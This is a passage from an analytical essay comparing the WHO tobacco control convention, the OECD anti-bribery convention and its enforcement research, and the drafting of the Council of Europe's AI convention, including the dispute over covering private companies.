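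The convention had no clause putting either health or trade first, which both health and trade ministries could accept. This left the question open in later disputes. *Framing health and foreign policy*, which criticises the convention for avoiding trade, describes a case that Philip Morris brought against Uruguay in 2010. The company argued that Uruguay's large health warnings infringed its trademarks. It relied on an investment treaty between Uruguay and Switzerland, one of the bilateral treaties that had spread since the UN Code of Conduct failed. Arbitrators rejected the claim in 2016, after Uruguay had spent six years defending its law.

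### Liability and the bar on reservations

American plaintiffs had won large payments and internal papers from cigarette companies, and campaigners hoped the treaty would help people and governments elsewhere do the same. Article 19 offered little help. Under it, parties "shall consider" passing laws or promoting existing ones on criminal and civil liability, "where necessary". They must exchange information about their laws and court decisions, but they have to help each other in legal proceedings only "as appropriate and mutually agreed" and within the limits of their own law.

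The convention does not give smokers with lung cancer a claim against cigarette companies if their country's courts do not allow one. To comply with the liability article, a government only has to consider changing its law. The article does preserve any right that governments already have to sue in each other's courts, which mattered because several had gone to American courts to recover money from cigarette companies. It also lets the parties return to the subject later. Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of large companies, counted liability among the issues that the convention skirted or addressed only vaguely.

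The tobacco negotiators could postpone liability and still agree on rules for warnings, advertising and smoke-free places, which reduce harm without a court case. Postponing it in the human rights treaty would leave victims with little, because a parent company's liability for harm abroad is close to that treaty's main purpose.

Article 30 forbids reservations, which let a state join a treaty but exclude or change some of its duties. The convention does not explain the ban, but the most likely reason is that reservations would have undone the compromises governments had negotiated. Governments had already written exceptions into the articles for states with particular legal problems, and the advertising exception in Article 13 came with minimum duties. With reservations, a government could have accepted the warnings on cigarette packs and rejected Article 13 completely, including those minimum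 duties. Other governments might then have regretted their own concessions.

The clause mattered enough for the United States to ask other governments to remove it in April 2003, after the last round. They did not, and it dropped its objection the following month. Barring reservations can deter some states from joining, but this convention had already made room for most of them in its wording:

| Subject | What each party must do | Room left to governments |
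|---|---|---|
| Health warnings | Cover at least 30 per cent of the main display areas of packs, within three years | Covering 50 per cent or more is only recommended |
| Smoke-free places | Protect people in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | A national government must act only where it has jurisdiction |
| Advertising | Ban it within five years | Restrictions are enough if the constitution prevents a ban |
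| Tobacco taxes | Report tax rates and trends in smoking | Each party sets its own taxes |
| Liability | Consider changing or promoting its laws | No duty to allow claims |

The convention sets exact duties on health warnings, with a deadline, while its tax article consists mostly of recommendations. This is odd as public health policy, since the convention recognizes taxes as an effective way to reduce smoking, but governments closely guard their control over taxation.

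### What the companies did

Weishaar and colleagues studied the tobacco companies' worldwide campaign against the convention through documents released in American litigation. They reviewed more than 4,500 documents, judged 1,366 relevant and drew on 119 in their article, 84 of them from British American Tobacco. They compared these with 34 earlier studies. Across both sources, they identified 14 arguments the companies made and ten tactics they used to spread those arguments or otherwise influence governments.

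One argument was that tobacco was a rich-country concern. At the World Economic Forum in 1999, BAT's chairman, Martin Broughton, said that the real issues in the developing world were problems like malnutrition, sanitation and infant mortality. Roger Bate, an economist with long-standing ties to the industry, had proposed to Philip Morris that it use malaria experts to create tension between poorer and richer countries. He wrote, "We can divide our opponents and win". BAT also questioned WHO's authority to negotiate a tobacco treaty, although two legal opinions it had commissioned said that WHO had that authority.

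Companies often preferred others to make their case. The International Tobacco Growers' Association (ITGA), which cigarette companies had created and funded, presented itself as the voice of farmers and warned that the convention could be disastrous for millions of people. In 1999 a manager at British American Tobacco (BAT) wrote that the association's staff were "supposed to be working for us at extreme arms length" and that BAT should be "in the ITGA's driver's seat". BAT hoped the association would persuade governments to ask for a study of the treaty's economic effects, which would delay the talks. Some farmers surely did fear for their income, and the convention obliges parties to promote alternatives for them where appropriate. But delegates could not tell how far the association spoke for farmers.

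BAT also turned to the International Chamber of Commerce, the business association that had lobbied governments to accept the bribery convention. Broughton joined the governing body of its British branch and urged its secretary general to seek a role in the tobacco talks. The company was less successful at persuading other industries that the tobacco convention would become a precedent for regulating them.

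Philip Morris said publicly that it broadly sympathised with the convention, while the other companies openly opposed it. But Philip Morris's private papers show that it was looking for outside allies who could "be more aggressive in opposing" the treaty. The public split still caused conflict between the companies and probably made it harder for them to maintain a common public position.

Much of the campaign involved lobbying through finance and trade ministries. Health ministers led most delegations and were likely to favour the treaty. A BAT paper said health ministers must be "won over or brought under control by Finance and Trade Ministers".

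### The German case

Grüning and colleagues traced this tactic in one country. They searched with 198 English and German terms, found more than 3,000 documents, coded 283 as directly relevant and used 74, most of them from BAT. Where possible, they checked their account against WHO's lists of participants, company and campaign websites, and a daily bulletin that campaigners published at the talks.

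In March 1999 a former press officer of the VdC, the German cigarette makers' association, posed as a journalist to interview a senior health official who sat on WHO's Executive Board. The official said he did not believe in radical measures such as advertising bans and could imagine working with the industry. The association circulated the interview to its members.

The VdC then alerted the economy, finance and agriculture ministries. Its director wrote to the finance ministry about the importance of tobacco tax and proposed that the ministries meet before the first session of WHO's working group in October 1999. The health ministry wanted to wait until after the session, but the meeting took place before it, and the health officials were surprised by how strongly the other ministries opposed the treaty. Against the health ministry's wishes, the ministries decided that Germany should support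 only measures on information, labelling and cigarette contents. According to an industry report, the German delegation was silent at the session.

Germany also helped keep tax and agriculture out of the European Commission's mandate to negotiate for EU members. BAT sent the VdC's account of Germany's position to a colleague in Central America and suggested that he show it to governments there.

The industry found another way into the talks through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which sets technical standards, including those for testing cigarettes. A former employee of Imperial Tobacco chaired ISO's tobacco committee. WHO wanted to join that committee, and ISO asked in return to take part in WHO's work on tobacco. WHO's own lists confirm that the chair attended both working group sessions and the first four negotiating rounds, but Grüning and colleagues do not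 establish whether the exchange secured his invitation.

Both studies are better evidence of what the companies tried than of what they achieved. The VdC claimed credit for the limits on the EU's mandate, but lobbyists have a reason to exaggerate their influence when reporting to the companies that pay them. The researchers did not have access to minutes of the negotiations, and relatively few company papers from this period are public. Germany had long opposed strict tobacco control, so it might have taken much the same position without the campaign. Grüning and colleagues acknowledge this but add that the earlier opposition also reflected industry influence.

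The change in the date of the ministries' meeting is stronger evidence of the VdC's influence than the general claims of success. The health ministry had planned a later date, the VdC worked against it through other ministries, and the meeting was moved a month earlier, as the VdC wanted. But the documents cannot show that the ministries would have decided differently at the later date.

### Article 5.3

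Because of the companies' record, negotiators included a rule that the bribery convention lacks. Article 5.3 requires parties, within their own law, to protect their health policies on tobacco control from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests". The preamble also says that governments need to be alert to the industry's efforts to undermine tobacco control.

Article 5.3 of the convention requires governments to prevent tobacco companies from using their access to officials to weaken tobacco control policy, but leaves the means to each government. Officials may still meet the companies. A health ministry drafting rules on cigarette packaging, for example, may need to know how long new packaging would take to print. In 2008 the parties adopted guidelines recommending that governments meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary, hold the meetings in public where possible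 and refuse partnerships with the companies. The guidelines, which also cover state-owned companies, are not binding in themselves, but they give campaigners and officials a standard to cite.

The companies' tactics reveal gaps in Article 5.3. The convention defines the tobacco industry as manufacturers, wholesale distributors and importers, which leaves out growers. A company-controlled growers' association may still represent the industry's "vested interests", but someone has to discover the connection first. The article also refers to public health policies, whereas the German cigarette makers worked through the finance and economy ministries. The duty binds the whole state, but a finance minister may not see a tobacco tax decision as health policy.

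Some companies argue that those who must follow a rule should have a say in it, and BAT called its exclusion from the talks a failure to consult. The usual reply is that cigarettes harm people when used as intended, so the industry's basic interest conflicts with the policy's purpose. That argument is harder to apply to an industry whose products are mostly useful. Campaigners also want to exclude business groups from the human rights treaty talks, but that treaty would cover nearly every kind of company.

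### Why the treaty passed

*Redressing the Corporate Cultivation of Consumption* attributes the convention's success to quickly formed coalitions of WHO member states and to civil society groups. The civil society groups mattered partly because they helped small delegations that could not follow every technical question alone, and publicised what the resisting governments were doing. But campaigners have worked just as persistently for the human rights treaty, so their efforts are not enough to explain the different outcomes.

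The structure of the negotiations also helped. WHO gave the project a permanent staff and a leader who wanted it to succeed. The Assembly could adopt a text by a two-thirds vote, so a government that held out to the end risked being outvoted. Opposing governments could therefore gain more by bargaining over the wording than by trying to block a treaty.

Flexible wording probably does more to explain why countries agreed to the convention unanimously than why it exists at all. The convention needed forty ratifications to enter into force, and these did not have to include the main cigarette-producing countries. It reached forty at the end of November 2004, more than two weeks before Germany ratified and without the United States. Supporters could therefore have brought a stronger treaty into force among themselves, and most of its measures would still have worked in their own countries. A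 bribery convention without Germany and the United States would have been much less useful to its parties, because companies from those two countries could have kept winning contracts with bribes.

However, a stronger text could have divided the EU, because Germany objected and EU members negotiated some subjects together. It might also have attracted fewer rich members, which would have left less money to help poorer ones. Some of the flexible clauses also suited supporters. Under the convention, each government carries out several general duties "in accordance with its capabilities", which made joining easier for states with few officials and little money.

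The treaty still had substance after the concessions. The exception to the advertising ban was written for the few countries with constitutional obstacles, so most countries still had to impose a full ban. The concessions on trade and liability weakened the treaty more, because they applied to every party. The United States won many of the changes it wanted but still did not ratify the treaty.

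## What the bribery and tobacco treaties changed

Nearly all the governments that negotiated the bribery and tobacco conventions later joined them, but joining a treaty does not ensure that a government enforces it. Even where governments do act, bribery or smoking might have fallen anyway. Researchers have found many more prosecutions for foreign bribery since 1997, most of them in the United States. They have also found that firms from member states bribe less, while some of their competitors bribe more. Studies of the tobacco convention's effect on smoking have reached conflicting results.

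### American prosecutions

Brewster counted 40 convictions and settlements that US authorities obtained under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act from 1977 to 1996, and 428 from 1997 to 2016. The ten largest fines averaged under $10 million in the earlier period and $484 million in the later one. Adjusted for inflation, the tenth-largest fine of the later period, paid by the French engineering company Technip, was still more than twice the ten largest of the earlier period combined.

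Foreign companies paid seven of the ten largest fines after 1997, including $800 million from Siemens of Germany and $772 million from Alstom of France. Before 1997, American firms paid almost all the largest fines. But most cases still involve American companies or their foreign subsidiaries. Research by Stephen Choi and Kevin Davis, cited by Brewster, found that the Justice Department fined foreign firms more heavily even after allowing for the size of the bribe and whether the firm had reported itself. Choi and Davis could not allow for the strength of the evidence or how much the firm cooperated, so the difference may not reflect bias.

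Brewster argues that the convention helped American prosecutors by making other governments more willing to cooperate. French investigators looking into Technip's bribes in Nigeria, for example, gave American officials leads on Technip and the American company Halliburton. The American case against the British arms maker BAE Systems drew on a British investigation that the United Kingdom had closed for political reasons.

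The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting fraud at the energy company Enron, also contributed. It required companies listed in the United States to assess their internal controls and made executives personally liable for the results. Companies searched their own records more thoroughly, found bribes and often reported them in the hope of lenient treatment. More foreign companies had also listed their shares in the United States by the late 1990s, which brought them under the bribery law.

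Brewster's yearly figures help separate these causes. From 1997 to 2000 the authorities concluded only 12 cases, or three a year, compared with two a year before. The yearly number passed ten in 2001, before Sarbanes-Oxley, which supports her view that the change had already begun. But 352 of the 428 cases date from 2007 or later. Some delay is normal because investigations abroad are slow, but over ten years Sarbanes-Oxley and self-reporting could well have contributed to the growth. The convention probably made tough enforcement politically acceptable but did not cause most of the later growth by itself.

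Other governments did much less. Brewster wrote in 2017 that the vast majority of OECD states enforced their bribery laws little or not at all, although Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom had begun to bring cases regularly. The OECD's peer reviews had pressed harder on enforcement since 2010, when a third phase began examining whether governments were actually punishing foreign bribery. *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky 2017) reports that OECD members opened 150 new investigations in the four years after the third phase began, up from 80 in the four years before, though a handful of countries accounted for most of the activity.

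The number of prosecutions is a poor measure of bribery, because it can rise when companies bribe more or when prosecutors look harder. Researchers needed other evidence to find out whether companies had changed their behaviour.

### Foreign firms in Vietnam

Jensen and Malesky used a large annual survey of foreign companies in Vietnam, but they could not rely on asking firms directly whether they had paid bribes. When the third phase of reviews began, the share of firms from member states that refused to answer a direct question about bribery rose from 26 to 33 per cent. A fall in admitted bribery might therefore have meant only that firms had become more careful about what they said.

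The researchers used a list experiment so that no firm had to admit to paying a bribe. Half of the firms, chosen at random, received a list of three ordinary ways to speed up registering a business, such as hiring a local law firm. They reported how many they had used, but not which. The other half received the same list plus a fourth item, paying an "informal charge". The average answer was 1.629 in the first group and 1.882 in the second. Because firms were assigned to the lists at random, the difference of 0.253 should come from the added item, which means that about 25 per cent of firms had paid a bribe.

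The share paying bribes changed as follows:

| Firm's home state | Registered before 2010 | Registered from 2010 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the convention | 30% | 22% | −8 |
| Outside the convention | 21% | 27% | +6 |

To separate the effect of the reviews from other changes in Vietnam, a difference-in-differences design subtracts the change among outside firms from the change among member firms. Bribery fell by 8 points among member firms and rose by 6 among outsiders, a relative fall of 14 points. In Jensen and Malesky's preferred model, which also accounts for features such as a firm's industry and size, the relative fall is 19.3 points.

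The method assumes that without the reviews, bribery by member firms would have changed as much as bribery by outsiders did. Jensen and Malesky note a common view that corruption among foreign investors grew after Vietnam joined the World Trade Organization in 2007. If that explains the outsiders' increase, the reviews kept member firms from increasing their bribery too. But outsiders may have bribed more because their competitors were bribing less. In that case the reviews also affected the comparison group, and part of the 19 points is extra bribery that the convention caused.

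It is also unclear why firms from member states changed their behaviour. Japan and South Korea had hardly enforced their laws, yet bribery by their firms fell by 21 points relative to firms from Taiwan and Singapore. Taiwan is a useful comparison because its dispute with China keeps it out of most international organisations, so its absence from the convention is little evidence of its attitude to bribery. Jensen and Malesky think firms feared that a published review of their conduct would damage their reputations. But they also found that bribery fell mainly among firms whose home states enforced actively. Firms from states with weak enforcement mostly bribed as much as before, while firms from outside the convention bribed more. Concern for reputation may therefore be enough to stop bribery from growing, but not to reduce it without real punishment.

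The survey covered bribes paid to register a business, which may not follow the same pattern as bribes for large contracts. Firms from member states were also about 14 points less likely to pay kickbacks for government contracts, but the kickback data covered only the past year, so Jensen and Malesky could not compare kickbacks before and after 2010. The list also misses bribes that a law firm or consultant paid on a client's behalf. Some firms from member states may have hidden their bribes rather than stopped paying them. Later research on Vietnam found that firms from states that enforced the convention were more likely to pass bribes through local subcontractors.

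### Leakage around the world

*"Leakage" in international regulatory regimes* (Chapman, Jensen and colleagues, 2021) presents a formal model of the outsiders' increase, in which the convention reduces bribery by member firms and raises it among others. Suppose a contract is worth 100 to an outside firm and a bribe costs 10. If member firms are bribing too, the outsider's bribe might have only a 5 per cent chance of winning the contract, so its expected gain of 5 is less than its cost. If the member firms stop bribing or leave the market and the chance rises to 15 per cent, the expected gain rises to 15, which is more than the bribe costs.

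The Duke Center for International Development describes the outsiders' increase in Vietnam as large enough to offset the fall among member firms, but that depends on the estimates used. About 59 per cent of the foreign investors came from member states, so an 8-point fall among them outweighs a 6-point rise among the rest. In Jensen and Malesky's preferred model, however, the rise among outsiders was 14 points and the fall among member firms only about 5, so the rise outweighs the fall.

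Crippa, Malesky and Picci (2026), in *Unpacking Compliance and "Leakages" in International Regimes*, tested the idea worldwide. They collected 1,445 alleged cases from 2000 to 2019 in which a company bribed an official of another country. They excluded the 787 cases that the company's home state was the first to pursue, because the number of such cases also depends on how thoroughly that state investigates. If Germany starts investigating its companies more thoroughly, for example, the number of known German cases will rise even if German companies are bribing less. The other 658 cases first came to light in the country where the bribe was paid or in a third country, so they are less affected by this problem.

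Countries entered the third phase of peer review at different times, most of them between 2010 and 2014. Crippa and colleagues compared the change in the number of cases for firms from countries that had entered this phase with the change for firms from countries that had not, including countries outside the convention. Before the reviews, the gap between the two groups showed no clear trend, which supports the comparison. They found no visible effect when they repeated the test with the dates of the second phase, in which reviewers looked less closely at enforcement. Joining the convention may therefore have mattered less than the later pressure to enforce it.

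Six years after a country entered the third phase, the yearly number of cases involving its firms had fallen by about one relative to the comparison group. This is a relative fall of 135 per cent from the average of 0.74 cases a year before the reviews. The fall can exceed 100 per cent because it combines changes in both groups. For example, if yearly cases fell by 0.5 in reviewed countries and rose by 0.5 in the others, the gap would change by 1, which is 135 per cent of 0.74. The estimate alone does not show how much of the change came from each group.

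To separate the two, Crippa and colleagues measured how strongly firms from reviewed countries competed with outsiders in each foreign market. Their measure combines how similar two countries' exports are with the outsider's share of the market's imports. Where there is little competition, outsiders have little to gain from their rivals' restraint, so any change should come from the reviewed countries' own firms. They took the effect in those markets as the amount of compliance everywhere and attributed any further change to leakage:

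| Competition with outsiders | Relative change in bribery | Part due to compliance | Outsiders' increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest third of markets | −100% | −100% | none |
| Middle third | −143% | −100% | +43% |
| Highest third | −286% | −100% | +186% |

The percentages are relative to an average of 0.0007 cases a year for each pair of home and host countries, which is low because most pairs have no known case in most years. The average covers pairs whose home country was not yet under the stricter reviews, so a fall of 100 per cent does not mean that reviewed countries' firms stopped bribing. The outsiders' increase was less than half as large as the reduction by reviewed countries' firms in the middle third, but almost twice as large in the highest third.

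The estimated size of the leakage depends heavily on the assumption that compliance was the same everywhere. Earlier research found that firms from member states reduced trade and investment in corrupt countries. If they withdrew most from the markets where outsiders competed hardest, their bribery would have fallen most there, and the table would exaggerate the leakage. The cases are also allegations, and 307 of the 658 were unresolved or had no known outcome. Still, outsiders' bribery also rose in the Vietnamese survey, and a survey and a set of legal cases are unlikely to share the same errors, so the evidence that leakage exists is fairly good, even though its size is much less certain.

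These results match the earlier example in which a third exporting state takes business from two states that restrain their firms. They also suggest that the convention probably reduced bribery in host countries where firms from member states mainly competed with each other, and may have increased it where those firms faced many rivals from non-member states.

### The American pause

The United States, the main enforcer, has since become less reliable. In February 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to review existing investigations under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and, with some exceptions, to open no new ones for 180 days. He argued that strict enforcement put American companies at a disadvantage. Prosecutors then dropped a case against two former executives of Cognizant, an American technology company, whom they had accused of authorising a bribe in India.

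New guidelines in June 2025 ended the pause but narrowed enforcement. Prosecutors had to give priority to bribery that involved drug cartels, threatened national security or took business from identifiable American companies, and they needed senior approval for new investigations. Some cases continued. In August the department declined to prosecute the insurer Liberty Mutual, which had reported bribes in India and gave up its profits from them. In November a Guatemalan subsidiary of the telecoms company Millicom agreed to pay about $118 million. Congress has not repealed the Act, so a later administration could still prosecute many of the bribes that companies pay now.

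The research on leakage partly supports the president's complaint, since firms outside the convention seem to gain when others stop bribing. Crippa and colleagues conclude instead that governments should bring more countries into the convention and make sure they all enforce it. American companies that returned to bribery would also take contracts from firms in other member states, whose governments would then have less reason to enforce their own laws.

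An enforcement policy based on national competitiveness is hard to reconcile with Article 5 of the convention, which rules out considerations of national economic interest. The OECD Working Group on Bribery, which runs the peer reviews, can question the American government and publish its criticism, but it cannot impose penalties. Drago Kos, then the group's chair, said of its members in 2015 that "we cannot literally force them to do anything".

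Criticism may also be less effective against the United States than against a smaller party, because the other parties have relied on American prosecutors. In 231 of the 658 cases that Crippa and colleagues used, the United States was the first to pursue the case even though neither the company nor the official was American. Britain, France and Switzerland set up a joint anti-corruption taskforce in March 2025, which may make up for some of the lost American enforcement. If it does not, known cases could fall while bribery rises, and researchers would find it harder to tell what the American retreat had changed.

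### Smoking after the tobacco convention

There is good evidence that the measures in the tobacco convention work. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) lists national studies that found benefits from higher taxes, advertising bans, health warnings, smoke-free places and help with quitting. One of the broadest studies, by Gravely and colleagues (2017), compared 126 countries and found that each additional measure a country fully implemented was associated with a fall of about 1.6 percentage points in its adult smoking rate between 2005 and 2015.

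Such studies do not show that the treaty reduced smoking, because governments might have adopted the measures without it. Thailand, for example, banned cigarette advertising about a decade before the convention. Hoffman and colleagues therefore tested whether the trend in cigarette consumption changed after governments adopted the treaty in 2003. They collected estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015, covering more than 95 per cent of the world's cigarette consumption.

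The researchers used an interrupted time series, which estimates the trend before an event and tests whether it changes afterwards. If consumption was falling by 20 cigarettes per adult each year before 2003 and kept falling at that rate, they would not attribute the continuing decline to the treaty. They also used the pre-2003 relationship between smoking and each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development to forecast consumption after 2003, then compared the forecasts with actual consumption.

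Neither method showed a significant change in the worldwide rate of decline. The result was the same when Hoffman and colleagues instead used 1999, when negotiations began, or the year the treaty became binding in each country. But annual consumption was more than 1,000 cigarettes per adult lower than forecast in high-income and European countries, and more than 500 higher in low- and middle-income and Asian countries.

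A possible reason, Hoffman suggested in a Medical Xpress article (2019), is that cigarette companies concentrated on countries that were slow to adopt controls. If so, the convention could have caused some harm. This resembles leakage in bribery, except that most of the countries concerned had joined the treaty. The evidence is much weaker than it is for bribery, because a difference between regions does not show where companies moved their marketing or why. Foreign companies looking for new customers also cannot explain much of the trend in China, where state-owned companies supply most of the cigarettes.

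Poirier told York University (2019) that the study "sets a new gold standard for how to evaluate international laws". The methods were careful, but nearly every country had joined the treaty, leaving too few outside it to form a good comparison group. A treaty can also influence governments before they ratify it, or even if they never do. The lack of a sudden change after 2003 is therefore evidence against a large, quick effect, but a gradual one would be harder to detect.

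*Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users* (2019), a reply in the same journal, the BMJ, agreed with the overall conclusions but argued that Hoffman and colleagues had not stressed the long-term value of treaties. This is a reasonable point, because the convention gives governments years to pass laws and keeps tobacco control on their agenda. But an effect that appears only over decades is very difficult to separate from the effects of rising incomes, changing habits and better knowledge of the risks.

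Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable result in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*. They also used interrupted time series, but counted smokers instead of cigarettes. They compared trends before and after ratification in 170 countries, excluding China. They focused on people under 25, who are the most likely to start smoking, and those aged 45 to 59, who are the most likely to have quit.

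Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million fewer smokers under 25 than earlier trends implied, a reduction of 15.5 per cent. Another 2 million people aged 45 to 59 had quit. The estimate of 24 million is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. It also depends on extending a curved trend ten years beyond the data used to fit it, and a small change in the curve could change the estimate substantially. The estimated fall in the share of young people who smoke, 7.5 per cent relative to the earlier trend, is more precise.

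The two studies' global findings can both be right, because a teenager who never starts smoking makes little difference to total cigarette sales for several years. But they disagree about where the gains occurred. Paraje and colleagues found the largest improvement among young people in low-income countries, and found that the decline in youth smoking slowed in high-income countries after ratification. Hoffman and colleagues found that rich countries did better than forecast and poorer ones did worse. China may account for part of the disagreement, since it has about a third of the world's smokers and smoking among its young people rose after ratification. China cannot explain the opposite results for rich countries, which are a reason to be cautious about treating either study as a measure of the treaty's effect.

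Taxes also make it harder to credit the favourable result to the convention. In the 23 countries where tax as a share of the price of the most popular cigarettes rose by at least 10 percentage points, the number of young smokers fell by 28.4 per cent relative to earlier trends, compared with 11.5 per cent in countries with smaller increases or none. Governments that raise taxes sharply probably also discourage smoking in other ways, so taxes may not explain the whole difference. But the convention leaves tax rates to each government, so the larger fall came in countries that took a step it does not require.

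### The protocol on illicit trade

Higher taxes work less well if people can buy smuggled cigarettes. In November 2012 the parties adopted the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products, the first protocol to the framework convention. It entered into force in September 2018, after forty ratifications. Only parties to the convention can join it, which excludes the United States. About 70 of the convention's 183 parties have joined.

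The protocol requires governments to license cigarette manufacturers, importers and exporters. Each party has five years to introduce a tracking system in which every packet carries a secure, unique marking. Customs officers who seize smuggled cigarettes should be able to find out where the cigarettes were made, which market they were meant for and where they left the legal supply chain. Governments can make companies pay for the system but cannot delegate their own duties under it to the industry, in keeping with Article 5.3 of the convention.

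Unlike most tobacco measures, tracking depends heavily on other governments, because a country cannot trace cigarettes that enter the illegal trade from a country without a tracking system. The protocol also requires equipment, inspectors and cooperation between customs services, which may be why fewer governments have joined it than have joined the convention.

The parties to the convention last met in Geneva in November 2025, and the parties to the protocol met there the following week. The first meeting's agenda included environmental damage from tobacco and the liability of cigarette companies, one of the subjects negotiators had postponed in 2003. Governments also discussed newer nicotine products, which were not yet common when negotiators wrote the convention. Governments disagree about whether vapes mainly help smokers quit or attract new users.

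### How visible compliance is

It is much easier to see whether a country is following the tobacco convention than the bribery convention. Anyone who buys a packet of cigarettes can measure the health warning, and a visitor can notice advertisements or smoke in a restaurant. Foreign governments and campaigners can check whether a country follows most of the rules without its government's help. The main exceptions are the rules on smuggling and private lobbying.

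The company and the official involved in a bribe both have reasons to conceal it. OECD reviewers can read a country's bribery law and count its prosecutions, but a low count may mean either that its companies are honest or that its prosecutors are not looking. The reviews are therefore better evidence of how governments behave than of how companies do.

Evidence of a treaty's results can be poor even when its rules are visible. *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015* describes the data that Hoffman and colleagues used. Fifteen years after governments signed the tobacco convention, it reported a lack of public figures suitable for a rigorous evaluation. Companies kept some of the data private, and the rest was scattered across national statistical agencies or came from models that smoothed out sudden changes.

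The evidence of an effect is clearer for the bribery convention than for the tobacco convention, even though bribery is harder to observe. Many exporting countries stayed outside the bribery convention or entered strict review later, so researchers can use them as a comparison group, though leakage makes it an imperfect one. Almost every country joined the tobacco convention, so researchers have no such group there.

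## The Council of Europe convention on artificial intelligence

The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law is the first binding treaty on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted it in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The convention has not entered into force, so researchers cannot yet study its effects. The main dispute in the negotiations was over private companies. Negotiators eventually obliged every party to address the risks from companies' AI, but let each decide how.

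### From feasibility study to final text

In May 2019 the organisation's Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, called for a study of whether a legal framework for AI was feasible. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) uses the published documents to reconstruct what happened next. That September the ministers set up a preparatory committee, CAHAI, which published the study in December 2020. The options included an ordinary convention, with concrete duties for states and rights for individuals, and a framework convention, the form WHO had used for tobacco. CAHAI expected governments to accept a framework convention more readily, and warned that detailed rules might be premature and that rigid ones might obstruct innovation.

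CAHAI recommended a text that states outside Europe could join. Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, held ten plenary sessions between April 2022 and March 2024. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), eleven non-member states took part: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

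States did much of the drafting in closed meetings. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* cites reporting by the news site Euractiv that the United States had proposed excluding campaign groups from these meetings. The committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, defended confidentiality, saying that delegates must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. When Stoyanova asked for the negotiating records in 2025, the secretariat replied that they were not public. Accounts of what each government wanted therefore rest largely on press reports and law firms' briefings.

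The published drafts are firmer evidence, and they show that the text became weaker. The drafts of June 2022 and February 2023 covered AI activities by public and private actors. They also gave people specific rights, such as the right to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. The draft of July 2023 dropped direct coverage of private actors and most of these rights. It kept the right to know, but the final text only requires governments to "seek to ensure" that people are told, "as appropriate for the context".

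### The bargain over companies

In June 2023, a month before that draft appeared, the Euractiv report *EU's AI ambitions at risk* described an American-led push to exclude private companies. The timing suggests American influence on the draft, but proving it would require the negotiating records.

By January 2024 the talks had stalled. *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, a briefing by the law firm Akin Gump, reports that the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies. They wanted an opt-in, under which the treaty would cover a country's companies only if its government chose to include them. The EU proposed an opt-out, under which the treaty would cover companies unless their government exempted them. Squire Patton Boggs (2024), another law firm, adds that the EU's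 opt-out would have applied only to certain obligations and for a limited time.

The EU was then completing its AI Act, which regulates companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU. Applying the treaty to companies would therefore have required little change at home, and the EU stood to gain if other governments adopted similar rules. The United States had been in much the same position on bribery after 1977. But it had no comparable federal law on AI, so it would have had to promise new regulation. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* says it is hard to see how the US Senate could approve any major new human rights commitments.

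European governments wanted American support because most leading AI companies are based in the United States, so the threat not to sign was effective. CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption* describes the dispute as unresolved in the final week of talks in March 2024. The United States, Canada and Japan had no vote, but their absence would have limited the treaty's reach. The United Kingdom, a member of the Council of Europe, backed them.

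Squire Patton Boggs concludes that the American opt-in proposal prevailed. That is mostly right, since the time-limited exemption was dropped and governments can choose whether to apply the treaty's detailed duties to companies. But under a pure opt-in, a government that declined would have had no obligation regarding companies, whereas the final text still requires it to address the risks.

The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024. The United States, Israel, the United Kingdom, the EU and six smaller European states signed it on 5 September at a conference in Vilnius. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025.

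### The wording of Article 3

Under Article 3(1)(a), each party "shall apply this Convention", with all its duties, to AI activities by "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". Public authorities include every level of government, from ministries to town councils, and private persons who exercise official powers. The activities cover a system's whole lifecycle, from design and data collection to retirement. The convention takes its broad definition of an AI system from the OECD, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions.

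Suppose a city uses AI software to check housing benefit applications, and the software wrongly flags one as fraudulent. The city is a public authority, so the convention applies in full. It also applies if the city pays a company to run the checks. Stoyanova expects disputes about what counts as acting on a public authority's behalf, because lawyers disagree about which functions are public.

Now suppose a bank refuses the same woman a loan because its AI software scores her as a bad risk. The bank is acting for itself, so Article 3(1)(b) applies. Its main phrases are:

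- **"Each Party shall address".** This is a binding duty. The explanatory report specifies that a government must adopt or maintain measures and cannot merely acknowledge the risks. But it does not necessarily have to pass a law, and the measures may be voluntary ones.
- **"risks and impacts".** Governments must deal with possible harm as well as harm that has occurred. The convention is concerned only with effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law.
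- **"by private actors to the extent not covered in subparagraph a".** This takes in all other companies, whatever their size or industry.
- **"in a manner conforming with the object and purpose of this Convention".** The measures must help keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Another party that thought them inadequate would have to rely mainly on this general standard.

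Each party must declare how it will carry out this duty when it signs or ratifies the convention. It can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain most of the convention's substance, to private companies or take "other appropriate measures". A party can change its declaration at any time, in either direction. The negotiators expected governments that chose other measures to develop their approaches over time, but set no deadline.

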